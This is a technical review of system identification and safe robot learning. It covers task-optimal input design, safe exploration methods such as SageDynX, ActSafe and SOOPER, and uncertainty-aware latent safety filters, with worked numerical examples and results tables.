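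The optimal signal, however, has the highest possible frequency, where a simple model is most likely to be wrong. Rohrs and colleagues' controller failed at such a frequency. Rapid switching also wears out valves and relays, and an engineer could include this wear in the quantity being minimized.

The calculation also uses the true values of a and b, so in practice the engineer would design the main experiment from a rough model fitted to a short preliminary test. Gevers described two benchmark studies of this two-step approach. In one, it significantly reduced the time needed to model an industrial process, and in the other, it significantly reduced how hard the test had to shake a flexible structure. He left open how well such designs withstand errors in the preliminary model. The theory he reviewed also assumed that the model could match the plant exactly, so it covered variance error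 but not bias.

### Exploring only what the task requires

The classical results mostly describe what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity. *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021) proves bounds that hold for any sufficiently large finite number of steps. In its setting, a learner explores an unknown linear system for T steps with a limit on average input power, then chooses a controller. The learner is judged only on that controller's excess cost, which is its cost minus that of the best possible controller.

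Let θ contain all the system's coefficients. The model-task Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the excess cost with respect to the estimated coefficients, taken at their true values. It measures how quickly errors in each direction become expensive. Let Γ be the average information per step about each combination of coefficients, which depends on how the exploration policy moves the states and inputs. The quantity that matters is

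Φ = tr(H Γ⁻¹)

which weights the uncertainty in each direction by how much it costs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess cost is at most a constant times

σ² × log(d/δ) × Φ / T

plus a term that shrinks faster, where σ² is the variance of the noise and d is the number of states. Wagenmaker and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. Apart from constants and the logarithm, no exploration policy with the same power, and no other way of using its data, can do better on all systems close to the true one.

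For the tank with minimum variance control, the excess variance is approximately

(Δa − 1.8Δb)²

where Δa and Δb are the errors in the estimates. Suppose the engineer estimates a as 1.08 instead of 0.9. If the estimate of b is 0.6, the calculated gain is still 1.8 and the error costs nothing. If the estimate of b is 0.4, the gain is 2.7 and the temperature's variance rises by 25%. Both models are equally far from the truth, but H gives weight only to the error that matters.

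Data that are ideal for optimizing performance may be useless for a safety claim about another controller. A plant with a = 1.8 and b = 1.0 also has a best gain of 1.8, so an engineer who confused it with the tank would still choose the best gain. But if an operator later raised the gain to 3, the tank would remain stable and the other plant would not. To allow for such changes, the engineer has to include them in the task.

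Since H and Γ depend on the unknown system, TOPLE, the algorithm Wagenmaker and colleagues propose, works in rounds. It begins with random inputs, then estimates the system and designs periodic inputs that minimise Φ for that estimate. Each round is twice as long as the one before.

To show how large the gain can be, they constructed a system with d equally persistent states in which errors in one state add far more to the control cost than errors in the others. Up to constant factors, the excess cost is d times TOPLE's for exploration that aims for an accurate model overall, and d² times TOPLE's for random noise, even if the engineer tunes the noise to the task. In simulations of 60,000 steps, TOPLE also did better than the alternatives, even though they had the advantage of using the true system to choose their inputs. It also did better on systems with randomly generated inputs and costs,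 which is better evidence for ordinary plants than an example built to make the difference large.

The same paper shows a drawback of learning during normal operation. Some adaptive controllers keep their total regret, the extra cost compared with the best controller, as low as theory allows, so that it grows with √T over T steps. For the standard task of balancing deviations against control effort, the final controller from such a method has an excess cost that shrinks no faster than 1/√T, compared with 1/T for TOPLE. After 10,000 steps, the difference is a factor of about 100, again ignoring constants.

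This seems to contradict Gevers and Ljung, who recommended testing with the optimal controller in the loop, but the tasks differ. Under minimum variance control, the best gain depends only on a/b, and running at that gain reveals any error in that ratio. When the objective also penalizes heater power, the best gain depends on a and b separately, and a controller that stays close to the optimum gives little information about the combination of a and b needed to tell them apart.

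### When designed inputs gain little

Designing inputs takes computation and expertise, which random inputs don't require. *High Effort, Low Gain* (Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli, 2025) examines when that effort is worthwhile for identification alone, without a control task. The engineer has a finite list of candidate systems, one of which is correct, and wants to identify it from as few steps as possible.

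For each wrong candidate model, a matrix W describes how much any input sequence would separate the model's predictions from those of the true system. With only one wrong candidate, the best input puts all its power along the eigenvector with W's largest eigenvalue. A random input spreads its power evenly, so it achieves the average of the eigenvalues. A designed input can therefore improve on a random one by at most the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the average. With several wrong candidates, the same comparison applies to a weighted combination of their matrices.

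In their simplest example, the system has one input, and two candidates differ only in how strongly one state affects another (0.1 or 0.2). All the eigenvalues are equal, so random inputs are optimal. Now suppose the system has nine more inputs, which drive parts the engineer already understands. A random signal would waste nine tenths of its power on them, and the ratio would be ten.

Even then, the saving may be much smaller than tenfold, because the system's own disturbances also help to tell the candidates apart. At 95% confidence, and with a total input power equal to the variance of the disturbance in each state, the lower bound by Chatzikiriakos and colleagues is about 210 steps with the best input and 390 with random ones. With a hundred times as much input power, it falls to about 5 steps with the best input and 40 with random ones. Careful design therefore saves a smaller share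 of the steps when the plant can tolerate only weak probing.

Their simulations fit this pattern. With four candidates that differed in a few specific coefficients, designed inputs identified the true system much faster than random ones. When they replaced the wrong candidates with 20 random variations on the true system, the advantage was much smaller. An older method that aims for overall accuracy then did about as well as random inputs. They did not test TOPLE, so the smaller advantage is not evidence against task-optimal exploration.

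The two papers' results are compatible. Designing the inputs helps when some combinations of coefficients matter much more than others, either because the engineer already knows most of the system or because the task is sensitive to only a few combinations. If the uncertainty has no structure and every coefficient matters equally, random inputs are close to the best choice. An engineer can use a rough model to estimate how much design would help before deciding how much effort to spend on it. Both papers assume a linear system whose states the engineer can measure. Both limit the average power of the input, but neither limits how far a test may push the temperature of a tank at any moment.

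### Staying within limits during the test

*Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design* (Liu and Khosravi, 2026) adds such limits. Its method identifies a stable linear system while the system follows a changing target, and it needs no informative data at the start. The unknowns are the coefficients of the impulse response, which describe how one input affects the output at each later step until the effect has faded. The engineer supplies a prior distribution for these coefficients, and the method updates it by Bayes' rule after each measurement.

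At every step, a computer plans a short sequence of inputs and applies only the first. Each plan must keep the output within its limit for every model in the current uncertainty set. Subject to that constraint, the computer minimizes the predicted tracking error minus a reward for exploration. Plans are cautious at first because the set is large, and become less so as it shrinks.

The output limit can restrict the input considerably at the start. In one of the paper's simulations, each coefficient had a prior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 8, the output limit was 200 and the input limit was 5. If there were 20 coefficients and the engineer used a 95% set, the output limit would allow a single pulse of up to 4.4. A constant input would have to stay below about 0.9, because the effects of successive inputs could add up.

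The method replaces the uncertainty set only when the new one fits inside the old. This keeps earlier safe plans safe, and Liu and Khosravi prove that if the planning problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step. They also divide the allowed error probability δ among the updates, as in a confidence sequence, so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every set contains the true coefficients. In the run they show, the target rose to 240, but the output stayed within its limit of 200.

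The guarantee depends on the prior distribution. If the engineer is too confident about the coefficients, the first uncertainty set may exclude the real plant, so even the first inputs may be unsafe. The prior, like the allowance for brake fade in the braking test, therefore needs support from design data or data from similar plants.

The exploration reward is also crude compared with task-optimal design. It increases with the total energy of recent inputs, regardless of which coefficients they help to determine, so a constant input receives the same reward as a varied one of equal energy. Liu and Khosravi acknowledge that their objective alone might never determine every coefficient, so they add a small random signal, tighten the limits to make room for it, and prove that the remaining uncertainty then shrinks to zero. A reward based on the model-task Hessian might produce a useful controller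 sooner, but it would rely on a poor estimate of the plant at the start, when the safety limits are tightest.

### Models that must also respect physical laws

Many methods for proving a controller safe require a model that is accurate and also has properties such as dissipativity, which roughly means that a system cannot release more energy than it has stored or received. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to build such properties into learned models. It lists choosing the best inputs while ensuring that the resulting model has the required properties as a key open question. Imposing a property rules out some models in advance, which changes which experiments would be most informative about the rest.

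An example from Sivaranjani and colleagues shows that a smaller uncertainty set is not always more useful. They simulated a mass on a spring with a damper and used the data to bound how strongly the system can amplify an input. Extending the record from 7 samples to 21 could only shrink the set of possible models, but it barely improved the bound. The input was a slow cosine that completed only about a sixth of a cycle in those 21 samples. They suggest using an input that excites the system more, or different starting conditions. Other methods choose each new input to test a property, but they tend to need many experiments, and the inputs may not be safe to apply.

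Every input to Liu and Khosravi's model stops having an effect after a fixed number of steps, so the model is stable by construction and avoids part of the problem. That stability doesn't make it dissipative, and their planner doesn't search for inputs that would help establish such a property. For now, an engineer whose safety proof relies on dissipativity has to assume the model is dissipative or verify it with separate tests.

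## Robots that must stay safe while gathering data

Liu and Khosravi's method keeps a plant within its limits during a test, but it assumes a stable linear system, and few robots are linear. A drone's response to its propellers depends on its tilt and speed, and a car's response to its steering changes as the tyres approach the limit of their grip. The transitions needed to check a safety claim often lie close to such limits. To show that a car can take a bend at 20 m/s, an engineer needs data from near that speed, but driving that fast before the claim is verified could put the car off the road.

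Safe exploration means gathering informative data while always keeping the robot within its limits, even at the start, when the model is least accurate. Most methods begin in a region the engineer already knows to be safe and expand it step by step.

### Creeping towards the edge

Suppose a robot drives across a floor that gets steeper. Its safety margin at any position is how many more degrees the floor could tilt before the robot tipped over. The robot's sensor measures this margin with an error of at most 0.5 degrees, and the engineer knows that the margin changes by at most 1 degree per metre. At the start, the sensor reads 4 degrees.

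The true margin at the start is between 3.5 and 4.5 degrees, so it cannot reach zero within the next 3.5 metres, and the robot can safely drive that far. The margin is most uncertain at the far end of that stretch, where it could be anything from 0 to 8 degrees, so measuring there is most informative. If the sensor reads 2.25 degrees there, the true margin is at least 1.75 degrees, and the certified region grows to 5.25 metres.

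The robot uses the lower end of the range to decide whether it may go somewhere and the width of the range to decide whether the trip is worthwhile. Researchers call this being pessimistic about safety and optimistic about information. An early version was SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. It tunes a system's settings without a model of the dynamics, so it suits simple controllers with a few settings.

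If the margin really falls by half a degree per metre, it reaches zero at 8 metres. With accurate readings, the robot moves to 3.5, 5.25, 6.1 and 6.6 metres and keeps getting closer to 7 metres without passing it, because the margin there is 0.5 degrees, the same as the sensor's maximum error. With a maximum error of 0.1 degrees, the robot could get almost to 7.8 metres.

### Confidence bounds for unknown dynamics

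Most robots have no sensor that measures the safety margin directly. The engineer has to predict where the robot will be several steps from now, which requires a model of its dynamics. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k(z, z′) sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related, where each input is a state and an action. After some measurements, the model gives a best estimate μ(z) of the state that follows z, and a standard deviation σ(z), where

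σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(z)

K contains the kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, k(z) contains those between z and the measured inputs, and s is the standard deviation of the noise. The measured outcomes don't appear in this formula, so the engineer can calculate in advance how much a measurement at any input would reduce the uncertainty, as with the information matrix.

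Suppose the kernel is e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two inputs, and s is 0.1. Before the robot collects any data, σ is 1 everywhere. One measurement reduces it to 0.10 at the measured input, 0.48 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.80 at a distance of 1. Each measurement therefore also improves the predictions for nearby states and actions, which the counts in a finite-state model do not do.

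The uncertainty set F contains every function that stays within √β × σ(z) of the estimate at every input. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, use a result by which F contains the true dynamics with probability at least 1 − δ, for all inputs and after every update, if

√β = B + √(ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(n/δ))

Here n is the number of state variables, and B is an upper limit on the size and roughness of the true function, measured by a norm that depends on the kernel. With B = 2, δ = 5%, one state variable and one measurement, √β is 5.3. An ordinary 95% interval uses 1.96 in place of √β, but it covers only one prediction at one time. B has the same role as the limit of 1 degree per metre on the sloping floor, and the engineer has to supply it.

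### Learning everything the robot can learn safely

Prajapat and colleagues consider a robot that learns in a single continuous run, without resets. The robot must keep its state and inputs within known limits. It begins in a safe set, a region where a known controller can keep it indefinitely. For their drone, the safe set consists of states close to a standstill.

The robot plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and every plan has to end in the safe set. The pessimistic set contains the policies that respect the limits for every model in F. The optimistic set contains the policies that respect them by a margin of ε for at least one model in F. If F contains the true dynamics, every pessimistic policy is safe under the true dynamics, and every policy that is safe under them by a margin of ε is in the optimistic set. New data rule out models, so the pessimistic set grows and the optimistic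 set shrinks.

In each round, the robot runs a pessimistic policy that at least one model in F predicts will take it somewhere the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Many earlier methods assumed that a robot could reach any measurement point it chose, but this robot may not get there, because it is steering with a model it is still learning. Prajapat and colleagues prove that it learns something whether or not it gets there. If it stays close to the predicted path, it reaches the uncertain place. If it strays far from that path, the model's predictions must have been uncertain somewhere along the way, and the robot has collected data there.

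Every plan therefore yields at least one measurement where the uncertainty was at least some smaller threshold, ε_c. This cannot continue forever, since for common kernels the information that the data can provide grows more slowly than the number of plans. The number of plans N is at most the largest value for which

N / (β × γ) ≤ C / ε_c²

where γ is the most information that the data from N plans could provide, and C depends on the noise and the length of the plans.

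When no pessimistic policy leads anywhere uncertain, the robot has achieved what Prajapat and colleagues call maximum safe dynamics learning. The pessimistic set then includes every policy that is safe by a margin of ε and connected to the policies the robot started with, apart from a short extra move inside the safe set. The proof is by contradiction. If such a policy were outside the pessimistic set, some policy just across the set's boundary would be safe by a margin of ε/2 under at least one model. That policy would be almost identical to a pessimistic policy, along whose path all the models nearly agree. The models' predictions would therefore differ by at most ε/2, so the policy would be safe under all of them and belong to the pessimistic set, a contradiction.

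As on the sloping floor, noise limits how small ε can be. The minimum also depends on how quickly nearby trajectories spread apart. In the pendulum test that Prajapat and colleagues ran, plans had 31 steps and noise was at most 0.001. With those values, and assuming that the model's uncertainty changes by at most 0.1 per unit of state, their formulas give a minimum ε of about 0.06 if nearby states move 20% closer together at every step, and about 14 if they stay the same distance apart. The pendulum's angular velocity has to stay between −2.5 and 2.5, so no policy could have a margin of 14, and the theorem would guarantee nothing about how much the robot learns. The safety argument doesn't need such a margin, because the robot only runs policies that are safe for every model in F.

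Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the data that any algorithm needs to find a near-optimal policy. Halving the tolerance raises this bound roughly fourfold for very smooth dynamics, and about 21-fold for a robot with six state variables and rougher dynamics (a Matérn kernel with smoothness 2.5).

Learning everything is wasteful if the robot has one task, so the practical algorithm, SageDynX, stops exploring when the reward it can guarantee is close to the best reward that any model in F still allows. It always has a safe plan for returning to the safe set, but it normally replans before returning.

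SageDynX was tested on a simulated pendulum, drone and racing car. Ten runs each with the drone and the car produced no violations and about a tenth of the regret of two alternatives. One alternative never updated its model, and the other finished exploring before it started the task. Calculating a control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time use.

The drone and car experiments support the algorithm's practical value more than the theorem, because Prajapat and colleagues checked each plan against only 15 sampled models, not all of F. The theory requires stricter limits to compensate for sampling, but they left these out and adjusted the number of samples until the algorithm worked well. Even if an engineer fixed a plan before drawing 15 models at random and found it safe for all of them, the plan could still violate the limits in up to 18% of plausible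 models, at 95% confidence. The check in the experiments is weaker than this because the planner optimises against the same 15 models, although frequent replanning helps.

### Limiting the average cost

Some methods limit a robot's expected total cost rather than constraining its state at every step. A collision might add 1 to this cost, and the engineer sets a limit for each episode (the period between resets). *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) defines safety this way. Its algorithm starts with a set of policies that the engineer knows to be safe. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the task and runs whichever safe policy should pass through the transitions where the learned model's predictions are most uncertain. This phase is necessary because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and a robot that seeks only reward might never collect the data needed to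 show that this policy is safe.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode stays within the budget in expectation. They also prove that, given enough episodes, the final policy is close to the best one reachable by gradual expansion. Their bound on the number of episodes needed grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

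With Gaussian processes, ActSafe had no safety violations during ten episodes on a simulated pendulum and ten on a cart that balances a pole. A version that used only the best-estimate model did have violations, as did an earlier method, OPAX. Like curiosity-driven collection for video models, OPAX seeks uncertain transitions without a safety constraint. The best-estimate version differs from ActSafe only in lacking pessimism, so the comparison is good evidence that pessimism prevented the violations. The tradeoff was a lower final reward than with either alternative.

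*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) proposes SOOPER, an algorithm that starts from a single cautious policy, which might come from a simulator or old data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. The robot takes the action if the total is below the budget; otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

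Suppose the budget is 10, the robot has already incurred a cost of 4, and the estimate for its next action is 5. The total is 9, which is within the budget, so the robot takes the action. The action costs 1, which brings the cost so far to 5, and the estimate for the following action is 6. The total would then be 11, which is over the budget, so the cautious policy takes over. The earlier check showed that this policy can be expected to finish within the budget.

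The check resembles the filters that override unsafe actions at deployment, but SOOPER also uses it in training. When the robot practises inside the learned model, an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The robot then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned, which gives it an incentive to find better routes that never trigger the switch. Wendl and colleagues also bound the total reward lost during learning, whereas the bound for ActSafe covers only performance after exploration.

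SOOPER kept its average cost within the budget on all five simulated tasks, where the dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy. It also met the constraint throughout learning in five repetitions on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. By the end of training, the car earned about twice the reward of its cautious policy. None of the other methods' tests described here used a physical robot.

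### Limiting the risk at each moment

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) studies systems with continuous random disturbances, such as a drone in gusty wind. A few numbers describe each possible control, and the robot runs each chosen control many times. From these runs, the method estimates where the system will be at each moment, how likely it is to be in the safe region, and how likely it is to finish somewhere from which it can be reset. It tries a new control only if the lower confidence bounds on both probabilities are high enough, and it picks the control with the most uncertain estimates among those that qualify. This works much like the robot on the sloping floor, with controls instead of positions.

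The test used a simulated vehicle in a square region, with the strongest disturbances around one point. After 1,000 rounds, Brogat-Motte and colleagues compared the predicted safety probabilities of 1,000 controls with the true ones. The mean squared error was 0.70 with the strictest thresholds, which allowed a 10% chance of being outside the safe region at any moment, and 0.0023 with no thresholds.

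An error of 0.70 is very large, because predicting 50% for every control would give at most 0.25. But the method's predictions fall towards zero far from the data, so most of the error probably comes from classing safe controls as unsafe. The theorem guarantees accuracy only for controls that the method has certified. Even for those, the number of runs required per control can grow with the cube of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, 1,000 rounds would require a billion runs per control, while the experiments used 200 simulated paths to estimate the probabilities.

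The four guarantees permit quite different outcomes, so an engineer should check which definition of safety a result uses:

| Source | What the guarantee limits | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Prajapat and colleagues | Every state and input | A violation, with total probability at most δ |
| As and colleagues | Expected total cost of an episode | A crash in one episode, if the average is within budget |
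| Wendl and colleagues | Expected total cost, with later costs discounted | The same, with late crashes counting for less |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | Chance of being outside the safe region at each moment | Many runs that leave the region at some point |

With a discount of 1% per step, a crash at step 300 counts only 5% as much as a crash at the start. A limit on the risk at each moment can also allow a much higher risk over a whole run. If a different tenth of the runs were outside the safe region at each of ten moments, every run would leave it once, even though the risk at each moment would be only 10%.

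### When the assumed smoothness is wrong

If the engineer assumes that the margin on the sloping floor changes by at most 1 degree per metre, but it can change by 2, the margin could reach zero after 1.75 metres, halfway through the certified step of 3.5 metres. The engineer could not detect this error from the first reading. Assuming a limit of 2 when the true limit is 1 is a much less serious mistake. The first step is then 1.75 metres and the robot needs more measurements, but it still gets almost to 7 metres.

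Brogat-Motte and colleagues therefore suggest overestimating the smoothness bound when it is unknown, which preserves safety but slows exploration. The engineer still needs some evidence that the estimate is high enough. Readings can show that it is too low. If the sensor reads 4 at one position and 1.5 a metre further on, the true margin has fallen by at least 1.5 degrees, which rules out a limit of 1. But no set of readings can prove the limit correct, because the floor may drop away just beyond the last one. Likewise, the brake tests could not reveal fade that started only above the highest speed tested.

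This assumption is harder to see with a Gaussian process, because the assumption is split between B and the kernel. If B is too low, the true dynamics may lie outside F from the start, and the probability of 1 − δ no longer applies. The kernel's settings matter just as much, and researchers often fit them to data. For the pendulum, Prajapat and colleagues chose them by maximum likelihood, using 27 initial points on a grid with three values of each variable. The angles on the grid were 94 degrees apart, so the initial data could have missed a narrow feature between them. A frictionless pendulum has no such feature, but a real joint can have one if it sticks at a particular angle.

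### Safe regions the robot cannot reach

If the floor is too steep between 8 and 10 metres but almost level beyond that, the robot will never certify the far side, because it would have to cross the dangerous part to collect data there. A safe crossing can also block the robot if the margin falls to 0.4 degrees at one point and then recovers. The robot can't certify that crossing even from accurate readings, because its sensor could be off by 0.5 degrees.

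Prajapat and colleagues' guarantee has the same restriction, so it covers only policies connected to the initial ones. Two policies are connected if one can be gradually changed into the other while remaining safe, so two routes can be disconnected even if they start and end in the same place. If a drone can fly past a pillar on either side, gradually changing the left-hand route into the right-hand one would send the drone into the pillar. What the drone learns on the left may well be enough to certify the right-hand route, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

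The engineer can change this by designing the data collection differently. Someone could carry the robot across to the level ground, giving it a second safe starting point. Alternatively, a sensor with an error of 0.1 degrees would let the robot certify the crossing with a margin of 0.4. A longer run with the same sensor and starting point would not help if the engineer has to allow for the full error in every reading.

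All four methods also need some kind of safe starting point, and SOOPER's requirement is particularly demanding. Its theory assumes that, from every state, the cautious policy's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best policy that meets the constraint. An engineer who trains the cautious policy in a simulator has to know how far the simulator can differ from reality. If the difference is larger than assumed, the cautious policy may be unsafe when it takes over.

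### From Gaussian processes to neural networks

Gaussian processes become impractical with camera images and very large datasets, so researchers replace them with neural networks. ActSafe's image version trains several networks, each of which compresses the images into an internal state and predicts how that state changes. The set of plausible models is then those few networks, and the disagreement among their predictions measures uncertainty. The proof requires the set to contain the true dynamics, but a few trained networks will almost never match them exactly. If none of the training data include a wet floor, the networks may all predict the same wrong braking distance.

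The network version also begins without protection. For its first 200,000 steps of data collection, As and colleagues do not penalize safety violations, because a network with random initial weights cannot predict danger. At the race car's 60 steps per second, that would be almost an hour of driving. They intend this phase to represent training in a controlled setting, and it makes up less than 5% of the data.

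After this phase, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than three other methods on three simulated navigation tasks but did not eliminate violations. Its reward was slightly lower than that of LAMBDA, one of the three methods. SOOPER met the constraint throughout its image test with the cart and pole. Its dynamics model relied on an image encoder that Wendl and colleagues had trained beforehand in a modified simulation.

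SOOPER's proof also sets the size of the penalty for uncertainty. With a discount of 1% per step, five state variables, noise of 0.1, a confidence multiplier of 3 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the formula gives a penalty of about 9,600 per unit of uncertainty. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add almost ten times the maximum cost at every step, and the cautious policy would rarely give up control. In the experiments, the penalty is tuned instead of being set by the formula. On the cart-and-pole task, raising it made the robot satisfy the constraint more reliably but reduced performance.

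Both proofs would apply to neural networks if their uncertainty estimates bounded their errors, and both papers cite methods for recalibrating those estimates. These methods compare predictions with data held back from training. If those data come from the same cautious exploration, they include few examples near the limits, where the safety claim depends most on the estimates. To check the estimates there, the engineer has to collect some data with safeguards in place, such as a tether for the drone or a wide empty surface for the car, and keep those data out of training.

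## Safety filters computed inside a learned world model

Safe exploration protects a robot while it gathers data, and a safety filter can protect it once it starts its ordinary work. Farokhi and colleagues' filter for linear systems checked only the next state, which is too late for a robot that needs several steps to stop. A filter that looks further ahead lets the usual policy act until a failure could become unavoidable, then overrides it. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, and a rule for switching between the usual policy and the fallback. If the robot starts where the fallback policy can protect it, and the monitor is always right, the robot stays safe however bad its usual policy is.

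### Working backwards from failure

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a way to calculate the states from which a robot can still avoid failure. It starts with a margin l(s), which measures how far state s is from failure and is negative once a failure has happened. The value V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have, starting from s, if it acts as safely as possible:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max V(s′) }

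The maximum is over the available actions, and s′ is the next state. If V(s) is negative, no sequence of actions can prevent a failure.

Suppose a robot drives towards the edge of a loading dock, and its margin is the distance to the edge. Each second it can change its speed by at most 1 m/s, and it travels at the new speed for that second. The calculation starts by setting V equal to the margin everywhere, then applies the formula repeatedly. After one pass, V at 3 m/s is the distance minus 2 m, because a braking robot still travels 2 m in the next second. After two passes it is the distance minus 3 m, and further passes don't change it. A robot moving at 3 m/s and 2 m from the edge therefore has a margin of 2 m but a V of −1 m, which means it will go over the edge even if it brakes as hard as it can.

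Suppose the robot is 7 m from the edge and its usual policy always proposes 3 m/s. The first proposal leads to a state with a value of 1, so the filter allows it. The second would lead to a state with a value of −2, so the filter brakes instead, and the robot stops 1 m from the edge.

### Moving the calculation into a latent space

A computer can store V in a table when the system has two state variables. Wang, Cohen and colleagues used a grid of about 159 million points for a car with five state variables, and they put the practical limit at about six. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so storing V in a table over images is impractical.

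In 2025, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy got around this limit with LatentSafe, which does the calculation inside a world model. An encoder compresses each camera image into a latent state, a shorter list of numbers, and the model predicts how an action changes that list. A classifier trained on images labelled safe or failed supplies the margin. A neural network then learns V by reinforcement learning on predicted rollouts, without moving the real robot. During operation, the filter predicts the latent state after each proposed action and overrides the action if that state's value is too low.

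The filter relies on the world model both to learn V and to check each action. The rollouts used to learn V start from recorded observations, so the exploration policy largely determines which states the network is trained on.

### Escapes that exist only in the model

Suppose the loading-dock log contains no hard braking from 3 m/s, and the model wrongly predicts that the robot can stop within 1 m. The filter then computes the value at 3 m/s as the distance to the edge minus 1 m, when it should subtract 3 m. If the robot is 5 m from the edge and its policy proposes another second at full speed, the robot would end up 2 m from the edge. The filter calculates a value of 1 there and does not intervene. The true value is −1, so the robot goes over the edge.

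The formula takes the maximum over actions, so a single falsely predicted escape makes a doomed state look safe, and each pass carries the error back to earlier states. Ross and Bagnell found the same weakness in planners.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car and two obstacles. The training images never showed the car entering one particular obstacle. When a predicted path entered that obstacle, the world model placed the car somewhere safe in the next frame.

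### Treating unfamiliar transitions as failures

Their method, UNISafe, adds a measure of epistemic uncertainty to the latent state. As in ActSafe's image version, the measure is the disagreement between several networks, here five for the robot arm and ten for the car. Starting from different random weights, each network learns to predict a mean and a variance for the next latent state. The uncertainty u of a transition is

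u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

where H is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Subtracting the second term removes the randomness that the networks attribute to the environment itself.

For example, one network might predict that a braking robot will travel 1.0 m while another predicts 1.4 m. If both give a standard deviation of 0.1 m, u is 0.68, but if both give 0.4 m, u is 0.12 because noise could explain most of the gap. If their predictions are identical, u is zero.

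The measure applies to a latent state and an action together. Checking only the predicted state would miss the car that jumped to safety, because its new position resembles positions in the training data. In a test where the training data contained no failures, a filter that checked only states classified 44% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe.

Seo and colleagues then change the margin to

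min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }

where z is the latent state, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. Any transition with u above ε now counts as a failure, just like driving off the dock. Because the backward calculation uses this margin, the filter also avoids states from which the robot could not help entering unfamiliar territory. An alarm that only detects unfamiliar states may go off when it is already too late to turn back.

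If even the fallback action is too uncertain, Seo and colleagues propose stopping the robot and asking for human help. Stopping is reasonable for a tabletop robot arm, but a car on a motorway would need another option.

### What the threshold guarantees

The threshold ε comes from conformal prediction, which uses the ranks of held-out measurements to bound how often a new one will be unusually large. For a robot playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues held out 30 runs. For each run, they found the uncertainty level that 90% of its steps did not exceed, and they used the 28th smallest of these 30 levels as ε. With probability at least 90%, no more than 10% of the steps in a new run from the same source will have uncertainty above ε.

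This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but not the number of dangerous transitions that the filter misses. If the networks always made identical predictions, u would be zero everywhere and the guarantee would hold, but the filter would never detect anything unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues argue that transitions above the threshold are reliably unfamiliar because they are rare in familiar data. That is a reason to take alarms seriously, but it gives no reason to believe that transitions below the threshold are familiar.

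The 90% figure is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With only 30 runs in each set, about one set in twenty would produce a threshold that fewer than 80% of new runs satisfy.

Even the limit on false alarms may no longer apply once the filter starts overriding actions. The calibration runs came from the policies that gathered the training data, but the filtered robot takes fallback actions and visits the states they lead to. Cao and Bansal (2026) acknowledge this problem in *When World Models Lie*, where their related guarantee can fail if the calibration data lack recovery actions.

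An engineer could run the filtered robot under supervision and recalibrate the filter's threshold on those runs. But a new threshold changes the next set of runs, much as each redesigned controller changed the data in identification for control. To get a valid check, the engineer has to freeze the filter and collect a final batch of runs with it.

### How much the missing data matter

Seo and colleagues directly tested the effect of the data on a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle. They began with 1,000 expert trajectories that never entered an unsafe state, then added different numbers of random trajectories. Because they knew the car's true dynamics, they could calculate the correct value of every state. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of safe states and the percentage of unsafe states that a filter classifies correctly.

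| Random trajectories added | Failure states in the data | Balanced accuracy, LatentSafe | Balanced accuracy, UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 6.7% | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 97% | 97% |

Without any failures in the data, LatentSafe did no better than calling every state safe. Adding ten random trajectories helped both filters more than adding the next ninety. With 500 trajectories, accounting for uncertainty made no difference, which suggests it is a partial substitute for data on failures. In simulation, collecting that data is the better choice because crashes do no damage.

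The next test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The 3,000 training trajectories came from a policy that Seo and colleagues had trained with the Dreamer algorithm. They also tested the filters on a diffusion policy trained to imitate 200 safe trajectories.

| Usual policy | Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
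| Dreamer | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Dreamer | LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Dreamer | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Diffusion | None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| Diffusion | LatentSafe | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| Diffusion | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

LatentSafe can override any policy, but it reduced failures only for the Dreamer policy, which had gathered its data, and increased them for the diffusion policy. Poor coverage is a plausible reason, since the diffusion policy probably visited states that were rare in the Dreamer policy's data.

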